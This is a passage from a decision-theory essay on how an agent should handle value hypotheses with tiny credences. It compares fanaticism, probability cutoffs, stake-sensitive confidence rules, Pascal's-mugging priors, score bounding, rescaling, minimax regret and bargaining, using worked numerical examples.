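An agent could avoid the fee by resolving at the start to refuse the swap and sticking to that plan. Facing a 49 per cent chance of disaster, it would then turn down an available zero result for a slight gain. Kosonen argues that no reasonable theory recommends this, however bad the disaster. The objection does not depend on exploitability being irrational, because a discounter would choose to lock in the gamble if it could.

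The same problem arises for an agent with a credibility floor of 0.01. Suppose its credence in a warning is 0.98 per cent, and there is a 2 per cent chance of evidence that would raise this to 49 per cent. Without that evidence, the credence falls to zero. The agent now ignores the warning because its credence is below the floor. On the hypotheses it does admit, stopping in response to the evidence would only waste a good opportunity. It therefore has a reason to pay someone to remove its chance to stop, whether it averages over those hypotheses or uses the worst-case rule. If the evidence then arrives, the agent would want that chance back.

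Kosonen also shows that a discounter will pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small increase in the probability of a good outcome, if the increase moves that probability across the threshold. She finds this less troubling, since the agent at least gets something for the money.

The worst-case rule has another weakness, unrelated to the cutoff. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider an agent that would rather bet on heads than bet that extraterrestrial life exists, and would rather bet on tails than bet that it doesn't. The worst-case rule produces these preferences if the admitted probabilities of life run from 0.3 to 0.7. A $100 bet on either side of the question is then worth $30 at worst, while the same bet on a fair coin is worth $50.

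Now suppose the agent learns whether "heads" and "life exists" have the same truth value. If they do, bets on heads and on life pay the same. If they don't, a bet on life pays exactly when a bet on tails does. If the agent would like tails at least as much as heads in the second case, it will stop preferring heads to life whatever it learns. If it would prefer heads to tails in that case, it will stop preferring tails to no life whatever it learns. Elga and Gustafsson argue that anyone who can foresee such a reversal is open to a money pump. Their assumptions are weak enough to cover most theories that treat unclear evidence differently from known chances.

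Fanatics are also vulnerable to money pumps. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ happy lives if that takes n tosses. Because the possible prizes grow without limit, a fanatic values the game above any prize it can pay. Suppose the fanatic holds a ticket for a slightly better game that pays 2ⁿ + 1. Once the result is known, the fanatic will pay $100 to swap the prize for a ticket to the ordinary game, which they value more than any prize they could have won. Foreseeing this, the fanatic pays $50 beforehand to block the swap, and so has paid to keep a ticket they already had. Money pumps therefore count against both sides of the dilemma and give a designer little help in choosing between them.

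### The case for accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because the alternatives conflict with principles that seem harder to give up. One argument concerns events we cannot influence. Suppose you can create one happy life for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of creating 11. A distant planet will have no happy lives if your gamble would succeed. Otherwise it will have from 1 to 10, with each number equally likely. The table gives the probability that the two places together contain at least a given number of happy lives.

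| Lives in total | One life for certain | The gamble |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 1 | 100% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 90% | 91% |
| At least 6 | 54% | 55% |
| At least 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble is at least as likely as the certain payoff to reach any given total, and more likely to reach most totals. This is called stochastic dominance, and almost everyone agrees that a dominant prospect is better. If lives on a planet we cannot affect are irrelevant to our choice, the gamble must also be better when the planet is empty. The argument works for any probability. If the chance is one in a million, a prize of 1,000,001 lives is enough. It also works for larger certain payoffs, and so leads to fanaticism.

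Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) replaces the distant planet with the ancient Indus Valley. As Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) explains the argument, we are very uncertain how well life went there, and enough uncertainty of the right kind makes a long-shot gamble stochastically dominate a safe option. Opponents of fanaticism must then prefer the gamble while they don't know the valley's history, yet hold that whatever archaeologists found, the gamble would be no better than the safe option. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

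Russell replies that the principles behind both arguments count against fanaticism when stated in full. If events we cannot affect are always irrelevant, that principle also applies to games with infinitely many possible prizes. He compares two copies of the coin game that yields 2ⁿ lives, one here and one far away, with two copies of a game that yields one life fewer. Each copy of the first game should be better than each copy of the second, so the first pair should be better than the second pair. But he links the coin tosses so that both pairs always yield the same total number of lives. The principle then implies that a prospect is better than itself, unless stochastic dominance fails or something besides the number of lives matters.

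Wilkinson's argument relies on the principle that one prospect cannot be better than another overall if it would be no better whatever we learned. Together with stochastic dominance, this principle rules out fanaticism. A game paying 2ⁿ + 1 stochastically dominates one paying 2ⁿ, so it is better. Yet whatever the better game turns out to pay, a fanatic who learns the amount would rather have the other game, still unplayed.

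Defenders can retreat to the narrower principle that distant events are irrelevant when our prospects have finitely many outcomes, or when those events are statistically independent of what we do. Both versions are consistent with stochastic dominance and still support fanaticism. Russell objects that the reason for believing the narrow version of such a principle usually supports the full one too. He also proves that a weaker principle about learning, combined with several further assumptions, implies fanaticism about gains or about losses. He doesn't say which side is right, and the arguments seem too evenly matched to oblige a designer to let H4 determine the decision.

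### Any credence in a reckless theory

Beckstead and Thomas add an argument that applies directly to uncertainty about value. Suppose that each theory in which the agent has some credence ranks prospects by expected utility, with utility functions u₁, u₂ and so on. Suppose that the agent also maximises the expectation of some function u. Finally, suppose that the agent follows the theories when they agree: if all of them rate A at least as good as B, it does not prefer B, and if one of them also rates A strictly better, it strictly prefers A. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 then implies

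u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where every weight αᵢ is positive. If any uᵢ is unbounded, so is u, and the agent is reckless however small that theory's weight.

For example, suppose x units of a good are worth 1 − 2⁻ˣ under one theory, which never exceeds 1, and x under another. Even if the second theory has a weight of only one billionth, the agent still prefers a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁵ units to 10 units for certain. The argument requires that more of the good be better under both theories or worse under both, as otherwise the values might cancel.

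Recklessness also extends to infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of a vast finite payoff beats a modest certainty, the same chance of an infinite payoff should beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they spend almost everything on research into infinite value and never become certain enough to stop.

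A cutoff blocks this argument by violating one of its assumptions. If the agent ignores excluded hypotheses, it is indifferent between two actions that differ only on an excluded hypothesis, so it does not follow the theories when they agree. If it uses excluded hypotheses to break ties, it does follow them, but no single utility function u can represent its preferences. The argument does not apply to the worst-case rule, which does not maximise expected utility. My Favourite Theory also avoids the argument, but only by ignoring every theory except one.

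### From outcomes to value hypotheses

These results depend to different degrees on a common scale. The devil's payoffs are all years of happy life, so "ten times as much" has a clear meaning. In the chain of warnings, the phrase has a clear meaning only if the scores of different hypotheses are comparable. They plainly are when, for example, two hypotheses agree about how bad suffering is but disagree about which animals can suffer. If one warning concerns broken promises and the next concerns lost beauty, there may be no fact about which is graver, in which case the chain cannot start.

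Harsanyi's theorem doesn't assume a common scale. It shows that the agent must act as if it had some set of positive weights, and any such set leads to recklessness. Tarsney's circle also arises without a common scale if we treat his four states as four value hypotheses with equal credence. Every step compares scores only within a column, and P0 is better than P4 on each hypothesis. So an agent that lets improvements on all the other hypotheses outweigh any loss on one improbable hypothesis will have circular preferences, even if no two hypotheses share a unit. A cutoff with a fixed admitted set avoids the circle because the same hypotheses count in every comparison.

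An exploiter can run the money pumps only if something observable could change the agent's credence in a warning. When rival accounts of value predict the same observations, nobody can run the pump that uses a 49 per cent credence or the one that links a coin to an unclear proposition. The arguments about distant planets and the Indus Valley instead concern how to handle factual uncertainty within a single hypothesis, on which happy lives matter wherever they occur.

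That last kind of uncertainty is easy to overlook, because each Vᵢ(a) is already an average over the possible effects of an action. A cutoff on hypotheses does not change this average. An agent that admits only H1 will make all 50,000 of the devil's trades if H1 values years of life in proportion to their number. When several hypotheses are admitted, the worst-case rule treats gains and harms differently. The agent will not chase tiny chances of vast gains if even one admitted hypothesis has an upper limit on value, since that hypothesis gives the lowest score. But if any admitted hypothesis has no lower limit, the agent will avoid tiny chances of vast harm whatever it must give up.

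The trilemma therefore implies that any transitive rule covering every probability and unlimited payoffs must be timid or reckless. Replacing the floor with a ratio, or shrinking credences gradually before they reach zero, cannot change that. One can still adopt a timid or reckless transitive rule, though each has drawbacks, or accept incomplete preferences.

How often timidity causes problems for an agent depends on the hypotheses on its list. H3 and H4 differ in credence by a factor of 29, so a floor of 0.005 separates them without excluding any hypothesis that is almost as credible as one it keeps. A floor of 0.0289 also admits H3 and excludes H4, but the agent would then ignore H3 if its credence in H3 fell by less than half a per cent of its current value.

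## Cutoffs that depend on the stakes or on the evidence

A fixed cutoff applies the same minimum credence to a warning of ruin as to a warning of slight damage. A cutoff could instead vary with how much is at stake in the decision, or with how well the evidence supports the agent's credences.

### More confidence for higher stakes

The decision theorist Brian Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence an agent should need in a probability judgement before relying on it. In his example, a regional governor must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor thinks a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 represents their views fairly, and approves the factory. The project falls through, and a company applies to grow genetically modified maize on the site. Pollen would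 reach the neighbouring fields with the same probability as the fumes, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times greater, and this time the governor hesitates.

Under the expected-value rule this hesitation makes no sense, since multiplying every result by 1,000 cannot change which option has the better average. Hill thinks it is reasonable, and explains why with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at least 990,000 are blue, and advisers who have not counted them estimate that at most ten are red. A small bet wins $10,000 if a randomly drawn ball is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. If the governor trusts the advisers, the bet is worth at least $9,989.90 on average. For a bet a thousand times larger, the governor may rely only on what is certain, which is that at most 10,000 balls are red. The large bet could then be worth as little as minus $100,000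 on average, so the governor accepts the small bet and refuses the large one.

The formal version has two parts. A confidence ranking is a family of sets of probability distributions, each contained in the next. An agent holds a judgement at a given level of confidence if the judgement is true of every distribution in the set for that level. Fewer judgements are true throughout a larger set, so larger sets represent higher confidence. The second part, the cautiousness coefficient D, assigns a set to each level of stakes. The value of an action a is then

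the lowest Σ P(s) × u(a, s) among the distributions P in D(σ(a))

where u(a, s) is the utility of the action's result in state s, and σ(a) is the stakes, which are higher the worse the action's worst result.

Hill (2025) applies the approach to climate policy in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*. Climate scientists have high confidence that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by at least 1.5°C, but only medium confidence that the warming would very likely be below 5°C. Under Hill's maxim, a planner who needs high confidence for a grave decision cannot rely on the 5°C limit.

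A standard argument for precise probabilities is that an agent without them will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, replies that an agent can avoid such bets even if the prices it will pay depend on the stakes. Someone who knows only that an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black ones and 20 white ones might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million on black, yet pay well over 10 cents for one that wins $1. Hill also sees a practical advantage in letting experts supply the confidence ranking while policymakers decide how much confidence a decision requires.

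Hill's model has a single, exact utility function, so all the uncertainty is about facts. We can adapt it by treating "H1 is correct", "H2 is correct" and so on as the states. If we leave H4 aside and the agent's best estimate of its credence in H3 is 2.9 per cent, the ambitious action averages 60.7 points and the modest one 55.7. With 1,000 points at risk, however, the agent may be confident only that the right figure is at most 5 per cent. The ambitious action's lowest average is then about 37.8. The modest action risks nothing, so its average stays at 55.7 and the agent chooses it. The agent is cautious because it doubts its own credences, not because it has excluded any hypothesis.

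A cutoff that depends on the stakes faces a problem because value hypotheses disagree about the stakes. Suppose an agent uses the worst-case rule with a floor that depends on the lowest score any action receives from an admitted hypothesis. The floor is 0.05 if that score is above −500, 0.0005 if it is below −50,000, and 0.01 in between. If the agent admits only H1 and H2, the lowest score is 0, so the floor is 0.05, which admits only H1 and H2. If it also admits H3, the lowest score is −1,000, so the floor is 0.01, which admits only those three. If it admits all four, the lowest score is −100,000, so the floor is 0.0005, which admits all four. All three sets are consistent with the rule, but each leads to a different action.

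The agent could calculate the stakes from every hypothesis on its list, but H4 would then lower the floor enough for H4 itself to be included. Hill's own framework involves a similar choice. One of the alternative measures of stakes he mentions is the probability of a result below some threshold, which the agent could calculate from either the smallest set in its ranking or the largest.

### Confidence functions with a minimum

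Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, give each probability distribution P its own degree of confidence φ(P), from 0 to 1. The agent discards distributions below a minimum m and values an action at

the lowest (1/φ(P)) × (expected utility under P) among the distributions with φ(P) ≥ m

Dividing expected utility by a number below 1 raises it, so a doubtful distribution is less likely to give the lowest value. Suppose an agent bets on drawing red from an urn with an unknown share r of red balls, and φ is 4r(1 − r), which equals 1 when r is one half and falls to 0 at either extreme. A cutoff of 0.75 for φ leaves every r from 0.25 to 0.75. An agent who only considers the worst case would value the bet at a quarter of the prize, while one who also divides by φ would value it at 0.25/0.75, or a third.

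The formula requires a worst possible consequence with a utility of zero. Without this requirement, dividing a negative score by a small φ would make the least credible warnings the most alarming. In their closing remarks, Chateauneuf and Faro suggest an extension in which the agent multiplies losses by φ and divides gains by it.

We could define φ as a hypothesis's credence divided by H1's, which makes it 0.048 for H3 and 0.0017 for H4. The ambitious action's loss of 1,000 on H3 then counts as 48, and its loss of 100,000 on H4 as 167. With m at 0.01, the agent excludes H4 and takes the modest action, whose lowest figure is 60. With m at 0.001, it includes H4 and waits. We could instead add 100,000 to every score, so that the worst is zero and the original formula applies. With m at 0.01, the ambitious action's figure on H3 is then 99,000/0.048, or about two million. That is far too high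 to be the minimum, so the shift makes the agent ignore H3, even though H3 passes the cutoff, and take the ambitious action.

The minimum m also does not depend on the stakes. Hill objects that φ combines how sure the agent is with how cautious it wants to be, so experts could not report φ without their taste for caution affecting the report.

### A simple family of cutoffs

To see what sensitivity to stakes can achieve, take a rule that admits a warning hypothesis if

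p × hᵍ > c

Here p is the hypothesis's credence, and h is its harm, meaning how far below zero the worst available action scores on that hypothesis. The term c is a constant, and the exponent g controls how much the stakes matter. When g is 0, the rule is an ordinary floor on credence. H1 and H2 involve no harm, so we admit them on their credence alone.

| g | H3 | H4 | H4 if its harm were 1,000,000 |
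|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 29 | 100 | 1,000 |

When g is 1, H4 enters before H3 as the agent lowers c, so no value of c admits H3 without H4. The agent therefore takes the ambitious action or waits, but never takes the modest action. When g is 0.5, H3 enters first, and any c between 0.32 and 0.92 leads to the modest action. The order changes when g is about 0.73.

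A g of 0.5 therefore gives an answer that looks sensible, but only because of the particular harm H4 predicts. If that harm were above 841,000, H4 would again enter before H3. In general, a hypothesis with credence p enters when its harm exceeds (c/p)^(1/g), which is finite for any g above zero. The next table sets c so that a credence of 0.02 is just enough for a harm of 1,000, so H3 enters in every column.

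| Credence | Harm needed, g = 1 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 in a million | 20 million | 4 × 10¹¹ | 10⁴⁶ |
| 1 in a trillion | 2 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10²³ | 10¹⁰⁶ |

Lowering g makes the required numbers enormous, but anyone can write down a larger one. Pascal's mugger would need only a few more symbols.

Adding a floor stops this. With g at 0.5 and the same c, a harm of 100 requires a credence of 6.3 per cent and a harm of 1,000 requires 2 per cent. If the agent also refuses every hypothesis below 0.2 per cent, the requirement stops falling once the harm reaches 100,000. The agent then ignores H4 whatever it predicts, but also ignores a warning of extinction with a credence of 0.19 per cent. The combined rule still improves on a plain floor of 0.2 per cent in one respect, because it can ignore mild warnings that the plain floor would admit.

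No other formula would do better on this point. Any rule of this kind sets a minimum credence for admitting a hypothesis, which depends on the size of the harm. If that minimum falls towards zero as the harm grows, any hypothesis can pass the cutoff if the claimed harm is large enough. If the minimum levels off above zero, hypotheses with credences below that level are excluded however large the harm. This is Beckstead and Thomas's choice between recklessness and timidity, applied to admitting hypotheses instead of to preference.

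### Whether choices cycle

A rule whose admitted set depends on the options might produce circular choices. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) gives an example, restated here with two value hypotheses, S and T. The agent's best estimate of its credence in S is 0.6. When it compares two actions, the stakes are the lowest score either can receive. If that score is zero or more, the agent uses 0.6. If it is −2,000, the agent is confident only that the credence lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and it judges each action by its lowest average score in that range.

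| Action | Score on S | Score on T | Average at 0.6 | Lowest average, 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Bold | 4,100 | −2,000 | 1,660 | 440 |
| Middling | 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 400 |

The agent uses the last column for any comparison involving the bold action, so it prefers safe to bold and bold to middling. Neither safe nor middling can lead to anything bad, so the agent uses 0.6 to compare them and prefers middling, which makes its preferences cyclic.

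The circle disappears if we assign stakes to each action instead of each pair. The bold action is then worth 440 in every comparison, the safe one 500 and the middling one 600. Hill proves that if an agent must rank every pair of actions and remain sensitive to stakes, only assigning stakes this way guarantees a transitive ranking.

An agent that need not rank every pair of actions can also avoid the problem by preferring one action to another only if the first is better under every credence in the relevant range. In the example, the agent prefers bold to middling and middling to safe, but has no preference between bold and safe. Hill shows that such preferences never cycle. If the agent can postpone the decision, it can look for evidence first. If it must choose at once, it can "go on hunches", as Hill puts it, and use its best estimate of 0.6. It then chooses the bold action, giving up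 the extra caution where the stakes are highest.

The power rule works better than Hill's example suggests, provided the agent combines it with the worst-case rule and measures harm from a fixed zero. Suppose the agent compares actions two at a time. The losing action gets its lowest score on a hypothesis where it does worse than its rival. If that hypothesis could be admitted only because of a large harm, the loser's own harm was large enough, so the hypothesis will count against the loser in every other comparison too. A circle of preferences is therefore impossible, because the losing score would have to fall at each step and still return to its starting value.

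Adding an action to the menu can still change the agent's choice among the others. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.01 in a warning on which the modest action scores −100 and waiting scores 0. With g at 0.5 and c at 0.63, the agent ignores the warning, because 0.01 × √100 is 0.1, which is below c. If the menu also includes a reckless action that scores −1,000,000 on the same warning, the figure rises to 10. The agent then considers the warning and switches from the modest action to waiting, although it would never take the reckless one. Judging each action only by the warnings that its own harm is large enough to admit also prevents this.

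### Credences that the evidence cannot support

A cutoff can also depend on the evidence behind a credence. In Rethink Priorities' argument for rounding down, the threshold is the point below which an agent cannot distinguish a probability from zero on its evidence. The same principles of rational choice apply below the threshold. The agent may still accept that it ought to maximise expected value, but it lacks the information to do so. By the same reasoning, it may treat 0.50001 as 0.5 if it cannot distinguish the two on its evidence.

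In Monton's variation on Pascal's mugging, a mugger promises you a billion dollars for your wallet, but a second mugger might come along and offer two billion. The expected-value rule requires you to compare the chance that the first will pay with the chance that the second will turn up. Both chances are tiny, and nobody has evidence that would settle which is larger.

Under this approach, two hypotheses with the same credence can deserve different treatment. If the agent's credence of 0.001 in H4 came from a long record in which one in a thousand similar judgements proved disastrously wrong, the evidence would distinguish it from zero and the agent should keep it. If the agent chose 0.001 only because it was reluctant to call H4 impossible, 0 and 0.002 fit the evidence equally well. Credences in value hypotheses are often of the second kind, since rival hypotheses may predict the same observations.

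Rethink Priorities notes a weakness in this permission to ignore a danger. It applies only if the evidence allows a credence of zero. Someone who always takes seriously a model on which the danger is impossible will therefore always be permitted to ignore the danger, while someone who thinks that no logically possible event deserves a probability of zero never will be.

The more troubling objection is that a real danger may be too new to have left any evidence. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, nearly caused catastrophic damage to the ozone layer. Nobody foresaw the danger, and scientists discovered it only decades later. An agent that rounded risks down to zero when it had no specific evidence for them would have ignored this one.

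One reply is that evidence can support a general warning even when it doesn't support any specific one. Rethink Priorities uses the example of chlorofluorocarbons to illustrate how past surprises may justify some credence that a new technology will do grave harm in a way nobody has thought of. An agent could therefore take "some unforeseen disaster" seriously while rounding the probability of each imagined mechanism down to zero. But this broad hypothesis counts against almost every new action, so it does little to help the agent choose among them.

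Rethink Priorities' answer in the asteroid case is to act on a higher figure within the range. This would also protect against a novel danger, but it makes the size of the claim matter again. The worse the threatened harm, the stronger the case for a higher figure, so a mugger can always make the threat large enough to qualify. A third reply is that rounding down applies to one decision at a time, and the agent can restore the hypothesis later if circumstances change, but this helps only if the first decision doesn't lead to the loss of everything at stake.

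Hill's proposal makes an agent more cautious when evidence is thin, whereas Rethink Priorities' approach makes it bolder, although in both the agent stops relying on poorly supported judgements. Rethink Priorities' agent drops the judgement that the danger has some positive probability, and is left with zero. Hill's governor drops the reassuring judgement that the probability is at most 1 in 100,000, and is left with a wider range that includes much higher figures. Hill's approach seems better for a novel and irreversible danger. Its drawback is that if an agent has no evidence at all about a threat, the widest range of probabilities runs up to 1, and the agent would treat an invented threat with high enough stakes as cautiously as a real one.

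### Priors that shrink as the claimed stakes grow

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to distrust very large claims before looking at any evidence for them. If N people exist, only a few of them can each control the fate of all N, so someone who knows nothing about their own position should assign a probability of roughly 1/N to being one of those few. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger then gains nothing by raising the number of victims, because the probability falls in proportion. At a prior of 1/N, the expected number of lives at stake is N × 1/N = 1, whether N is a thousand or 10¹⁰⁰. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* also proposes a prior that falls in proportion as the stakes rise, to limit how much the agent can lose.

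This closes the gap in the power rule. With p equal to 1/N and harm equal to N, p × hᵍ is N^(g − 1), which never rises with N if g is 1 or less. The agent still responds to evidence. If the mugger performs a feat that is 1,000 times more likely if the powers are real than if they are not, the expected number of lives rises to about 1,000 for every N much larger than 1,000, so claiming an even larger N makes almost no difference.

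The penalty does not solve every problem with large stakes. De Blanc's problem remains because infinitely many threats can still contribute one expected life each, so the agent also needs to penalise complicated hypotheses. Hanson's argument depends on the number of people affected, so it does not obviously apply to a threat to make a single person suffer for 10¹⁰⁰ years.

Critics also object that the penalty can stop an agent from learning. Suppose a simple physical theory fits every observation and implies that our descendants could number 10¹⁰⁰⁰ if we avoid extinction. We could then affect 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lives, and the penalty makes the prior probability of that so low that the agent needs about 3,300 bits of evidence to reach even odds. If the theory implied numbers as large as those in Yudkowsky's mugging, no lifetime of observation would provide enough evidence, so the agent would have to reject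 the theory however well it fitted.

The defence is that ordinary dangers are much smaller. A threat to ten billion people has a prior of one in ten billion. Ten independent tests would bring the odds to about even if each result were ten times more likely when the threat is real. Many decision-makers also have good evidence about their own position. A health minister, for example, knows that the job affects millions of people.

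A novel danger may not allow such tests, and the penalty then lowers an agent's credence in it precisely because it threatens so many people. More generally, a credence should reflect how the world is, and an agent should not reduce one merely because it dislikes the resulting choice. Hanson's argument answers this objection for claims about unusual power over other people, since it gives a reason to think such power is rare.

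It gives no comparable reason to doubt a hypothesis about value. We could still penalise one in proportion to its stakes, for example by multiplying H4's credence by 1,000/100,000. The expected-value rule would then favour the ambitious action again, by 59.6 to 54.7. But if we restated H4's scores in units half the size, the penalty would double, though the hypothesis would be the same. The penalty could also make well-established facts count against a hypothesis. Suppose a value hypothesis implies that a common farming practice gravely harms animals. The hypothesis would start with a lower credence the more animals there were, even though farmers know roughly how many they keep.

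## Limiting a hypothesis's influence instead of excluding it

A designer can also keep every hypothesis at its original credence and limit how much any one can affect the decision. The trimmed mean and the median do this by ignoring extreme scores. Other rules compress the scores, compare each action with the best one available, or treat the hypotheses as parties that must agree. One way to compare these rules is to ask whether a grave warning with a credence of about 3 per cent, such as H3, can change the choice, and whether a hypothesis with a credence of 0.1 per cent, such as H4, can determine it.

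### Bounding the scores

Suppose the agent averages over all four hypotheses but counts any score below −10,000 as −10,000. H4 then lowers the average of each active option by 10 points instead of 100, and the agent takes the ambitious action, which averages 50.6 against 45.7 for the modest one. If H3 predicted a loss of 2,000 instead of 1,000, the ambitious action's average would fall to 21.6 and the agent would take the modest one. With this bound, H3 can change the choice if the harm it predicts is grave enough, but H4 can't make the agent wait, however much harm it predicts.

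The right bound, however, depends on the decision. If the other hypotheses favour one action by D points on average, a hypothesis with a credence of 3 per cent can reverse the choice only if it favours the other action by more than about 32D. At a credence of 0.1 per cent, the threshold is about 999D. A bound between those two figures lets the first hypothesis reverse the choice but not the second, as desired. But a bound that suits a choice about a power station will let H4 determine many minor choices, such as what to have for lunch, because D is much smaller for them.

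Bounding also requires the full common scale, including levels. If we subtracted a million from each of H3's three scores, all of them would fall below the bound and H3 would have no influence. Bounding also gives no weight to harm beyond the bound, which is the problem in Kosonen's lollipop case. With a bound of −10,000 on outcomes, a certain loss of 6,000 counts as worse than an even chance of losing a million.

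Beckstead and Thomas doubt that value has a lower limit, since each additional year of bad life does not seem less bad than the one before. Under the expected-value rule, a limit on value is equivalent to timidity. They also object that a limit makes the importance of an action depend on remote events. If enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies, total value would be near its upper limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would count as a trivial improvement.

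### Rescaling each hypothesis

The agent can rescale each hypothesis's values so that the worst available action scores 0 and the best scores 1, instead of choosing a bound. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares this to range voting, in which voters score every option and the highest total wins.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Ambitious | Modest | Waiting |
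|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| H2 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
| H3 | 0.029 | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| H4 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.03 |

H4 can now change the gap between two actions by at most 0.001, so it matters only when the two actions score almost equally on the other hypotheses. But H3 has lost its influence too. The ambitious action scores 0 on H3 whether the predicted loss is 1,000 or a billion, and the agent would choose the modest action only if its credence in H3 were at least about 28 per cent.

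The case for rescaling is that we often have no evidence about the common scale. In *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), a system infers several people's reward functions from their behaviour. Behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of these functions, but the scale can affect which policy has the highest total. Rescaling removes the ambiguity by assuming that the same amount is at stake under every hypothesis in every decision. That is hard to believe for H5, under which the three actions differed by only two points.

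Because the agent rescales for each decision, a hypothesis's weight changes with the available actions. Rescaling therefore avoids Harsanyi's theorem, under which each theory has one fixed weight, but it also means that an unwanted option can affect the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally.

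| Grant | All species matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

If the grant-maker splits credence equally and considers only the first three grants, the rescaled averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so the grant-maker chooses the disease programme. Adding the rat experiments to the list makes the other three grants score almost equally well on the first theory. The averages for cash and the disease programme become 0.93 and 0.91, so the grant-maker chooses cash instead.

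Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest fixing this by rescaling with only the options that no other option beats on every theory. The fix works here because cash is better than the rat experiments on both theories. But if the experiments scored 11 on the humans-only theory, they would stay in the calculation and cash would win again.

### Minimax regret

An action's regret under a hypothesis is the best score available under that hypothesis minus the action's own score. *Minimax regret* selects the action whose highest regret across the hypotheses is lowest. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses this rule for a finite set of possible decision problems, which may differ in their rewards and in how the world responds to actions.

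| Hypothesis | Ambitious | Modest | Waiting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H1 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| H2 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| H3 | 1,040 | 0 | 40 |
| H4 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Highest regret | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 |

Regret compares scores only within a hypothesis, so the extra million points of misery don't change H5's regrets of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent takes the modest action in both versions of that example. Minimax regret therefore requires comparing gains and losses across hypotheses, but not score levels.

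Under minimax regret, the agent still waits when all four hypotheses are admitted. Waiting gives up 100 points on H1, so H4 determines the choice only if acting would lose more than 100 points on H4. Under the ordinary worst-case rule, a loss of one point was enough. H4's credence still makes no difference. Without H4, the agent takes the modest action, because its highest regret is 40, compared with 100 for waiting and 1,040 for the remaining action. Minimax regret therefore takes the 3 per cent warning into account, but it still needs a cutoff to prevent the 0.1 per cent hypothesis from determining the choice.

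Rescaling the hypotheses first doesn't remove this need. The ambitious action is then the worst on H3, the modest action is tied for worst on H4, and waiting is the worst on H1, so all three have a highest regret of 1 and the agent can't use the rule to choose between them. If the agent excludes H4, the modest action's highest regret falls to 0.4 and the agent selects that action.

Regret can also depend on options the agent rejects. Suppose the agent admits H1, H2 and H3, and we add a fourth action that scores 2,000 on H1, 0 on H2 and −5,000 on H3. The agent rejects it, because its regret on H3 is 5,040. But the highest regrets of the ambitious and modest actions are now 1,900 and 1,940, both on H1, so the agent switches from the modest action to the ambitious one. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the related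 point that a limit on regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another. Its method therefore estimates the weights each stakeholder places on different goals, because those weights remain usable when the options change.

Regret has worked better when the uncertainty is about situations instead of values. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that runs to the corner does nearly as well on average as one that looks for cheese. An adversary that chooses mazes where the mouse's regret is high will put the cheese elsewhere. The paper proves that if a policy's maximum regret is within some margin of the lowest possible, its performance is within the same margin of optimal on any mix of the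 mazes. In the experiments, training based on regret was more robust than ordinary training, though it sometimes failed.

They also show that maximising the worst-case reward lacks this guarantee when even the best policy earns little in some mazes, because such a maze can supply the lowest score whatever the mouse does, much as H5 did after the subtraction. However, the guarantee for regret relies on the mouse seeing which maze it is in and on the researchers having a reliable signal of the true goal, and an agent unsure of what is valuable has no equivalent of either.

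### Bargaining between hypotheses

Another approach treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from economics. It selects the option that maximises

(V₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (V₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (Vₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

where dᵢ is the value on Hᵢ of the *disagreement point*, the result if the parties fail to agree. The options include lotteries between actions, and no hypothesis may end up worse off than at the disagreement point.

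The formula doesn't require the hypotheses' scores to share a common scale. Multiplying one hypothesis's scores by 10, or adding a constant to them, leaves the choice unchanged as long as dᵢ changes in the same way. Splitting a hypothesis into identical copies also makes no difference, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent. A designer who worries about thirty variants of H3 might therefore prefer bargaining to most cutoffs.

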